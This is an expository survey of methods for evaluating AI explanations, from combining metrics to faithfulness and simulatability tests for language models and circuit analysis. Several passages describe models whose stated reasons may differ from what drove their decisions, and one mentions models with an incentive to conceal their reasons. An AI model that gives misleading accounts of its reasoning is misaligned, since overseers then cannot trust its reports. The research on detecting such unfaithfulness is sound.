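Averaging these scores also assumes that 0.3 on one scale means the same as 0.3 on the other. There is no reason to think so when the metrics measure different things, as parsimony might be the share of features that the explanans leaves out and fidelity a correlation. A common response is to rescale each metric so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, but then the ranking of two methods can depend on a third. If only A and B are compared, each gets 1 on one metric and 0 on the other, so they tie at 0.5. Suppose a third method has a fidelity of 0.6 and a parsimony of 0. It is no better than A or B on either metric, but it lowers the bottom of the parsimony scale, so A's rescaled parsimony rises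 from 0 to 0.5. A then averages 0.75, while B still averages 0.5. If the third method instead had a fidelity of 0 and a parsimony of 0.3, B would average 0.83 and A 0.5.

Reporting the metrics separately avoids these problems, but someone still has to choose a method. One option is to set a minimum for the most important quality, then compare the methods that meet it on the other qualities. A bank could require a fidelity of at least 0.8 and choose the most concise method that qualifies. Setting a minimum is as much a judgement as choosing weights, but it is easier to explain and challenge because people can ask directly why 0.7 would not have been enough.

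### What studies should report

If researchers cannot avoid these choices, they can at least state them. Sarpong and Commey designed their checklist for studies that use feature attributions. They group the assumptions behind an attribution into five choices, and most methods involve only some of them.

| Choice | Question it answers | Example in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | Fill in a missing record from all applicants, or only from similar ones |
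| Reference | Compared with what? | The average applicant, or applicants who were just approved |
| Path | By what route does the method get from the reference to the input? | Change debt and income together, or one after the other |
| Perturbation distribution | Which inputs count as nearby? | Debt ratios within 10 points of hers, or within 20 |
| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through the network? | The refusal score, or its difference from a reference score |

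The path is the least familiar of these, but it can matter as much as the others. In the model that multiplies a debt problem by an income problem, the baseline can be an applicant with neither. Integrated Gradients normally changes both features together in a straight line, which gives each an attribution of 0.5. If the path changes debt first, the output stays at 0 until income starts to change, so debt gets 0 and income gets 1. Both results add up to the correct total. A paper that reports either one without the path leaves out information readers need to interpret it.

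Such a list lets a reader check whether two studies are comparable and rerun the calculation. It would have made some disagreements between LIME and SHAP easier to diagnose. But the five choices describe how researchers produced an explanans, not how they scored it, so evaluations need a separate statement. Shanklin and colleagues ask for one that gives the comparisons, the assessment, the way of combining them, and the reasons for choosing them.

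Neither statement would show what a researcher tried and abandoned. If she tested 30 versions of a metric and reported only the best, her paper could describe that version in full and still mislead readers. To prevent this, she would have to publish her settings in advance or report all 30 results.

### Is better evaluation worth pursuing?

Some critics consider these repairs a waste of effort. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), a team of 49 from universities and companies, argue that the field's problems lie in its foundations and that trying to reform it may make them worse. They object to explanations of complex models that are produced after training to win users' trust. They accept that the same tools can help developers find faults.

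Their most ambitious argument, the proxy model paradox, concerns explanations by a second, simpler model. Let M₁ be the bank's model and M₂ the surrogate that is supposed to explain it:

1. If M₂ matches M₁ completely and faithfully, M₁ is no longer a black box, and nobody needed a surrogate.
2. If M₂ does not match M₁, the relation between them is itself unclear, so someone needs a third model, M₃, to explain it.
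3. M₃ faces the same choice. Either it is complete, and the surrogates were unnecessary, or it needs a fourth model, and so on without end.

Afroogh and colleagues compare this to Russell's paradox, a contradiction in early set theory, but an explanation that makes itself unnecessary by succeeding is not a contradiction. The second step is also doubtful, because an imperfect surrogate does not need another surrogate to explain its imperfections. The bank can run both models on 1,000 applications and count how often they agree. If they agree on 970, anyone who relies on the surrogate knows that it will differ from the original model roughly 3% of the time.

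The first step also requires too much, because one question can be answered correctly without a complete account of the network. "Without the debt, her score would have been 0.5" can be exactly right while the rest of the model remains as opaque as before. The definitions also contain part of the conclusion, since Afroogh and colleagues define explainable AI as the use of a second model, or of measures of a variable's importance, that is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The purpose of evaluation is to reduce what is unknown about faithfulness.

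They argue more convincingly that an average score can hide where explanations fail. Surrogates tend to be least accurate near a model's decision boundary, where cases are hardest and people most want an explanation. Suppose 50 of the bank's 1,000 applications are close to the threshold, and the surrogate is wrong about 20 of these and 10 of the others. Its accuracy is 97 per cent overall but only 60 per cent for the close cases. Evaluators can deal with this by scoring the close cases separately, so the problem is not a reason to reject evaluation itself.

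Another of their examples is a system that used a language model to choose protocols for brain scans. Heatmaps marked the words that mattered to the model, and they passed an erasure test because removing the marked words made the model much less accurate. Yet experts who reviewed the heatmaps found that they often missed the medically decisive words and emphasised generic ones. Afroogh and colleagues point out that the fault could lie in the model, the heatmaps or the test, and that nobody could tell which. This is a real difficulty, but the two results are compatible, because the test measured which words the model used and the experts judged which words it should have used. If the model relied on generic words, the heatmaps marked them correctly, and the hospital learned something important about the model.

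Afroogh and colleagues also consider whether expert checks would help. They argue that experts who approve an unfaithful explanation only create "expert-endorsed misinformation". This is true if the experts judge whether an explanation sounds right, but not if someone tests the explanation's claim by changing the input and running the model again.

Their evidence includes a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI model with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians notice the bias. This is a good reason not to treat explanations as a safeguard, but showing that the explanations did harm would require comparing that figure with the effect of the same biased model without them.

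Afroogh and colleagues want to replace explanations for users with expert verification of what a system does, through standard tests, review panels, certificates and audits. They compare this to paracetamol, which doctors prescribed safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. This is sensible for many purposes, and a hospital probably learns more from a good trial of a diagnostic system than from the system's heatmaps. It works less well for a borrower who has been refused a loan. Even if the bank's model were certified as right 95 per cent of the time, she wouldn't know whether it refused her because of her postcode, and American law requires lenders to give her the reasons. The bank also can't verify its refusals, because it never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid.

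The proposal would not remove the need to evaluate explanations either. Afroogh and colleagues want to keep LIME, SHAP and similar methods as tools for developers, and they say these interpretations should be reliable and faithful. A developer who uses SHAP to look for a fault therefore still needs a way to check whether its output is right. Stefan Haufe, a member of the team, is also the first author of the paper that called for repairing the field with precise definitions and tests with known answers.

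## Do the terms and the scores carry over to language models?

Most of the scores described so far were designed for models that turn a fixed set of features into a class or a number, whereas a language model turns text into text. Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads an application and writes a decision. The applicant can ask the model why it refused her, and it will generate a fluent answer. The distinction between explanandum and explanans still applies, but both can take new forms.

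### What is explained, and by what

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position it computes a probability for every possible next token.

| Explanandum | Question in the loan case | Typical explanans |
|---|---|---|
| One token | Why was "refuse" more probable than "approve"? | A feature attribution over the words of the application, or a circuit |
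| A whole answer | Why did the model write this letter? | The model's own account, or the reasoning it wrote before the letter |
| A disposition across prompts | Which applicants does the model refuse? | A general rule |
| An internal feature | What makes this pattern of activity appear? | A short description, such as "mentions of missed payments" |

A single token fits the triple (θ, x, y), with the text so far as x and a possible next token as y. A whole answer is harder to explain because the software usually draws each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. If "refuse" has a probability of 0.7, the model may refuse an application today and approve the same one tomorrow. An account of the model can explain the 0.7 but not why a particular token was drawn. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore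 distinguishes the model, which computes the probabilities, from the system around it, which includes the sampling method and any tools.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that describes one of its dispositions by stating "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'". This would be a poor policy, but if the statement is accurate, it is a good explanans, because anyone can use it to predict what the model will refuse.

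A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is said to perform a task. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers look for circuits as well as features because feature descriptions treat each feature in isolation, while much of a model's behaviour comes from many components working together.

### Why a model's account of itself needs its own check

When the applicant asks for reasons, the model generates its reply from a new input, which consists of the application, the decision and her question. The reply may draw on traces of the computation that led to the refusal, but nothing guarantees this. For example, the model may cite debt because refusal letters in its training data usually cite debt.

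Reasoning that the model writes before its decision can influence that decision, because it becomes part of the input. But the applicant's postcode may make "refuse" nearly certain whatever the reasoning contains. An evaluator can test for this by altering or deleting the reasoning and checking whether the decision changes.

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* with an invented clinic that decides which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. Under a simple points system, an abnormal heart trace and a raised level of the protein troponin count 1 point each, and an age over 65 counts 0.5. Patients with at least 2 points see the specialist. A nurse can work out that a patient with 1.5 points will qualify if the troponin test comes back positive. When a doctor asks a chatbot what would happen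 if only the troponin result changed, it replies that this depends on the overall picture. Pafla and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's reasons do not commit it to anything the staff can check. The dialogue is scripted, though, and a real chatbot might give a definite answer, which the clinic could check by changing the troponin result and running the chatbot again.

Language models can also be wrong about why their actions work. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had them tune software and explain the results. When they could observe little of what determined the outcome, they often succeeded but gave the wrong mechanism. When they could observe more, they often diagnosed the problem correctly but failed to fix it. Their explanations were coherent in both cases. The explanandum was an event in the world, so the experiment does not show whether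 the models describe their own decisions correctly.

### Changing the input and comparing the reasons

One test compares a model's stated reasons with the effect of an edit:

1. Ask the model for a decision and its reasons.
2. Change one detail of the input, such as the applicant's age, and ask again.
3. If the decision changes, check whether the reasons mention that detail.
4. Repeat this for many inputs, and compute the share of decision-changing edits that the reasons mention.

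If 40 of 100 edits change the decision and the reasons include the edited detail in 30 of those cases, the score is 75 per cent. A model that listed every entry on the form as a reason would score 100 per cent, so the evaluator also needs to count how often the reasons include details that made no difference.

In another version, the evaluator adds a hint, such as a note that a supervisor expects a refusal, and checks whether the model reports following it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object that such hints sway newer models less and less often, which leaves few cases to score. They also criticise tests that insert random words, because the altered inputs may be irrelevant or unlike real ones. They quote Anthropic's statement, in the document published with Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning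 was faithful.

### Having a second model predict the first

Simulatability tests usually ask people to predict a model's outputs, but another language model can make the predictions instead. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, built an early benchmark of this kind. It contains yes/no questions on 12 topics related to safety, such as hiring decisions and harmful requests. The questions have no objectively correct answer, so a predictor cannot succeed just by knowing the subject. The procedure is as follows:

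1. Record the probability with which a model answers "yes" to many questions.
2. Apply an explanation method to each answer.
3. Show GPT-4 ten of these questions with their answers and explanantia, chosen for their similarity to a new question.
4. Have GPT-4 predict the model's probability of answering "yes" to the new question, for which it sees no explanans.
5. Compare the prediction ỹ with the actual probability y.

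The main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for which lower is better:

KL = y log(y / ỹ) + (1 − y) log((1 − y) / (1 − ỹ))

With natural logarithms, predicting 0.6 when the actual probability is 0.8 gives a divergence of 0.09. The table shows the averages for the two small models that Mills and colleagues tested.

| What GPT-4 saw besides the ten answers | flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl | vicuna-7b |
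|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Similar questions with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Mills and colleagues concluded that no method beat the control without explanations when averaged across the topics. The difference between 0.09 and 0.10 in one column is not a consistent improvement. They also checked that GPT-4 made better predictions when given explanations known to be correct, so the failure was not simply due to GPT-4 being unable to use explanations.

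Results for newer models are better. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned records from seven datasets into short descriptions, for example of a patient or an employee, and asked yes/no questions about them. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer for a real record that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

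NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it adds 9 of the 30 points available, so its NSG is 30 per cent. Across the 18 models, the NSG ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. It also varied by subject, from an average of 6 per cent for moral dilemmas to 43 per cent for diabetes.

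The predictors in the 2026 test saw the explanation of a nearly identical case, while GPT-4 in ALMANACS had to generalise from explanations of other questions to a less familiar one. The 2026 result therefore does not show that newer models have solved the problem ALMANACS posed.

Mayne and colleagues also found that 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one case, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 answered that the car should continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it answered that the car should swerve. Such failures did not mostly involve protected characteristics. In a task of predicting people's incomes, predictors were misled more often when education or occupation changed, but no more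 often when sex, race or age did.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether the models have special knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with its own explanation | NSG with an outside explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
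| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were consistently better, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But explanations written by other models produced about nine tenths of the gain, although those models had no access to the internals of the model they were explaining. A high NSG is therefore mainly evidence that an explanation helps predict the model's answers in similar cases, and much weaker evidence that it describes how the model reached its answer.

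The test is also limited to yes/no answers and gives only an average. As Mayne and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show what happens when a model has an incentive to conceal its reasons. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using both people and language models as predictors. Mayne and colleagues describe the results of that test as positive.

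### Predictors that ignore the explanation

A predictor can also do well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a biography. The classifier had got half of the test cases wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would score 50 per cent. On several datasets, predictors scored over 70 per cent when they saw only the task and the names of the classes, so they must have reproduced at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes without any information about it. Explanations added little to these scores. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, a method that described "dentist" by terms such as "teeth" scored the same as one that used "Professor" and "Faculty".

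Replacing the class names with "Class_0" and "Class_1" forces the predictor to use the information it receives, but it also lets an explanation score well by revealing the class name. Poché and colleagues showed this by adding a sham method that gives only the name of the predicted class as its explanation. This revealed that "Class_0" meant "surgeon" but nothing about how the classifier recognised surgeons, yet the sham method beat every real one. They recommend adding such a method to every test with hidden class names, using several predictors, and including more cases that the classifier gets wrong. Mayne and colleagues' test is less vulnerable to this problem because the predictor already has the original answer, and the score measures only what the explanation adds.

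### Scoring the description of a feature

A description of an internal feature should predict when the feature is active. Researchers need to automate this check because there are so many features. Mills and colleagues mention a 2023 project by Bills and colleagues that produced a description for every neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL. The check works as follows:

1. Record how active the feature is at each word of many texts.
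2. Have a language model write a description based on some of the texts.
3. Give only the description to another language model, and have it predict the activity at each word of the remaining texts.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity.

Suppose a neuron responds to four words as follows:

| Word | Actual activity | Predicted from "missed payments" | Predicted from "anything late" |
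|---|---|---|---|
| "overdue" | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| "late", about a train | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| "arrears" | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| "income" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | | 0.81 | 0.94 |

The broader description scores better because it covers the train. If the evaluator had used only texts about loans, the two descriptions would have tied.

A high correlation shows when the neuron is active but not whether the bank's model uses it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from Harding for saying that internal activity represents a property. The activity must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the activity to misrepresent the property. The correlation covers only the first condition. To test the third, an evaluator could copy the neuron's activity from an application with missed payments into a run on an application without any. The model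 should then become more likely to treat the applicant as a late payer.

### Testing a circuit by intervention

To test whether a group of components matters, researchers change its activity and observe the output. Goodfire, an interpretability company, removed 18 neurons from a language model, and its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, examined how much such a demonstration proves, using small models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. The main experiment can be illustrated with a question about the Eiffel Tower:

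1. Ask for the capital of the country where the tower stands. Measure how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "France".
2. Ask which country the tower is in, and record the activity of the neurons.
3. Find 12 neurons whose recorded values weaken the preference for "Paris" when copied into the run on the original question.
4. Copy all 12 values and see whether the model now prefers "France".
5. Do the same with 12 random neurons, and with each of the 4,096 subsets of the chosen 12.

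Copying the chosen neurons reversed the preference in 28 of 32 cases across three models, and copying random neurons never did. The full group was rarely necessary, and sometimes one neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference. But copying values from an unrelated question also weakened the original preference considerably, so part of the effect was due to disruption.

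The result can also depend on what replaces the original activity, which is the problem of choosing a baseline again, now inside the network. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model answered questions about capitals. Its preference for the correct answer fell by 27 per cent. Replacing their activity with values from other questions about capitals had almost no effect, because these neurons were about equally active for every question. The model relied on their usual activity, but that activity apparently contained no information specific to Paris.

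A circuit found for one task may not be specific to that task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of large components, switching off a task's own circuit reduced accuracy about as much as switching off another task's circuit. Testing only the task's own circuit would not have shown this. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their task but much less consistent.

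### What makes a mechanistic explanation good?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain networks by their internal workings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require its explanations to meet four conditions:

- Model-level: the explanation concerns the network, not the sampling or tools around it.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: it gives the steps from cause to effect without gaps.
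- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that a test could refute.

A sentence such as "I refused because of your debt" may be falsifiable, but it does not give the steps inside the network.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it implies at each layer match the model's activity there, over a given set of inputs. In the earlier example, one model used the bank's record of missed payments and another used the credit bureau's identical copy. The explanation "the model uses the bureau's copy" predicts every real decision of both models but describes the workings of only one.

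Their second paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), is about how to choose between explanations that meet the four conditions. It draws on four traditions in the philosophy of science for a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

| Tradition | What counts in an explanation's favour |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | It was plausible beforehand, makes definite predictions, makes the observations probable and connects them with each other |
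| Kuhnian, after Thomas Kuhn | It is accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple, and successful on new observations |
| Deutschian, after David Deutsch | It is falsifiable and hard to vary |
| Nomological, after Hempel and Oppenheim | It appeals to general laws |

"Hard to vary" means that no small change to the explanation E would improve the balance between accuracy and complexity:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

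Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observations, and k(E) measures its complexity. Suppose an explanation gives the bank's decisions a probability of 0.5, and adding "except for teachers" raises this to 0.6. With logarithms to base 2, the exception adds 0.26 bits of accuracy. If stating the exception takes 10 bits, the explanation is better without it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that research on circuits does well on accuracy and falsifiability but rarely connects one circuit with another or finds general laws. They favour compact proofs, which use an explanation to prove how well a model performs. Suppose a small model receives two numbers from 0 to 99, giving 10,000 possible inputs, and should return the larger. Its parameters show that it assigns each number a weight and returns the number with the higher weight.

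| Basis of the proof | Checks needed | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 10,000 | 100% |
| "The weight always rises with the number" | 99 | 100% |
| "The weight rises with the number up to 89" | 89 | at least 81% |

The explanation in the second row only requires comparing each weight with the next. The one in the third row covers only the 90 × 90 inputs with no number above 89, so it proves less, even though the model never makes a mistake. A false explanation would fail its checks. A good explanation therefore gives a short proof of high accuracy, so the method rewards both simplicity and accuracy.

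In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this on a similar task with one-layer networks and found that better understanding led to shorter proofs. But small unexplained errors accumulated and made the proofs harder to shorten. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that nobody knows how to get informative results for much larger models. The method also needs a definition of correct performance, and the bank has none for applicants it refused.

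### When several circuits fit

All of this is easier if each behaviour has one correct mechanistic explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is true on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways.

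They first searched for circuits whose outputs always matched those of the full network, and for ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logical steps. They found many such circuits, and several valid readings of the same circuit. They then took candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that corresponded to each algorithm's intermediate steps. "Exclusive or", for example, can be computed as "at least one, but not both" or as "only the first, or only the second". To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm and the corresponding neurons in the network, and compared the outputs. Two different algorithms matched perfectly, each in several places in the network.

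Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation, the "ur-explanation". Méloux and colleagues' result does not refute this directly, because explanatory faithfulness requires a match at every layer, while a circuit can pass their tests and still leave out neurons. But a complete match would be little simpler than the network itself. A shorter explanation requires deciding what to omit, and different omissions can give different explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on its purpose and the precision required, so their uniqueness claim helps little in choosing between two short explanations. Simplicity, one of the virtues they look for in an explanation, may help, but two circuits can be equally simple.

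Sometimes both circuits are real. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2024 study of the language model Llama-2 7B in which several parallel pathways wrote the answer at the same time. As with the bank that refuses applicants for either of two problems, it would be a mistake to present one pathway as the whole explanation. Researchers can guard against this by looking for a second circuit after they find the first. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) measures how different two such circuits are by the intersection over union of their connections.

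Researchers can test circuit-finding methods on networks whose mechanisms are already known. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a 2024 benchmark by Gupta and colleagues that uses artificial tasks for this purpose. As with data that has planted answers, researchers build a network around a known algorithm and count how many of the right components a method finds. If the planted circuit has five components and a method returns six, of which four are right, it has found 80 per cent of the circuit, and a third of the components it returned are wrong. The network may also have learned another way to do the task, so researchers first have to switch off the planted components and confirm that the network can no longer do the task.
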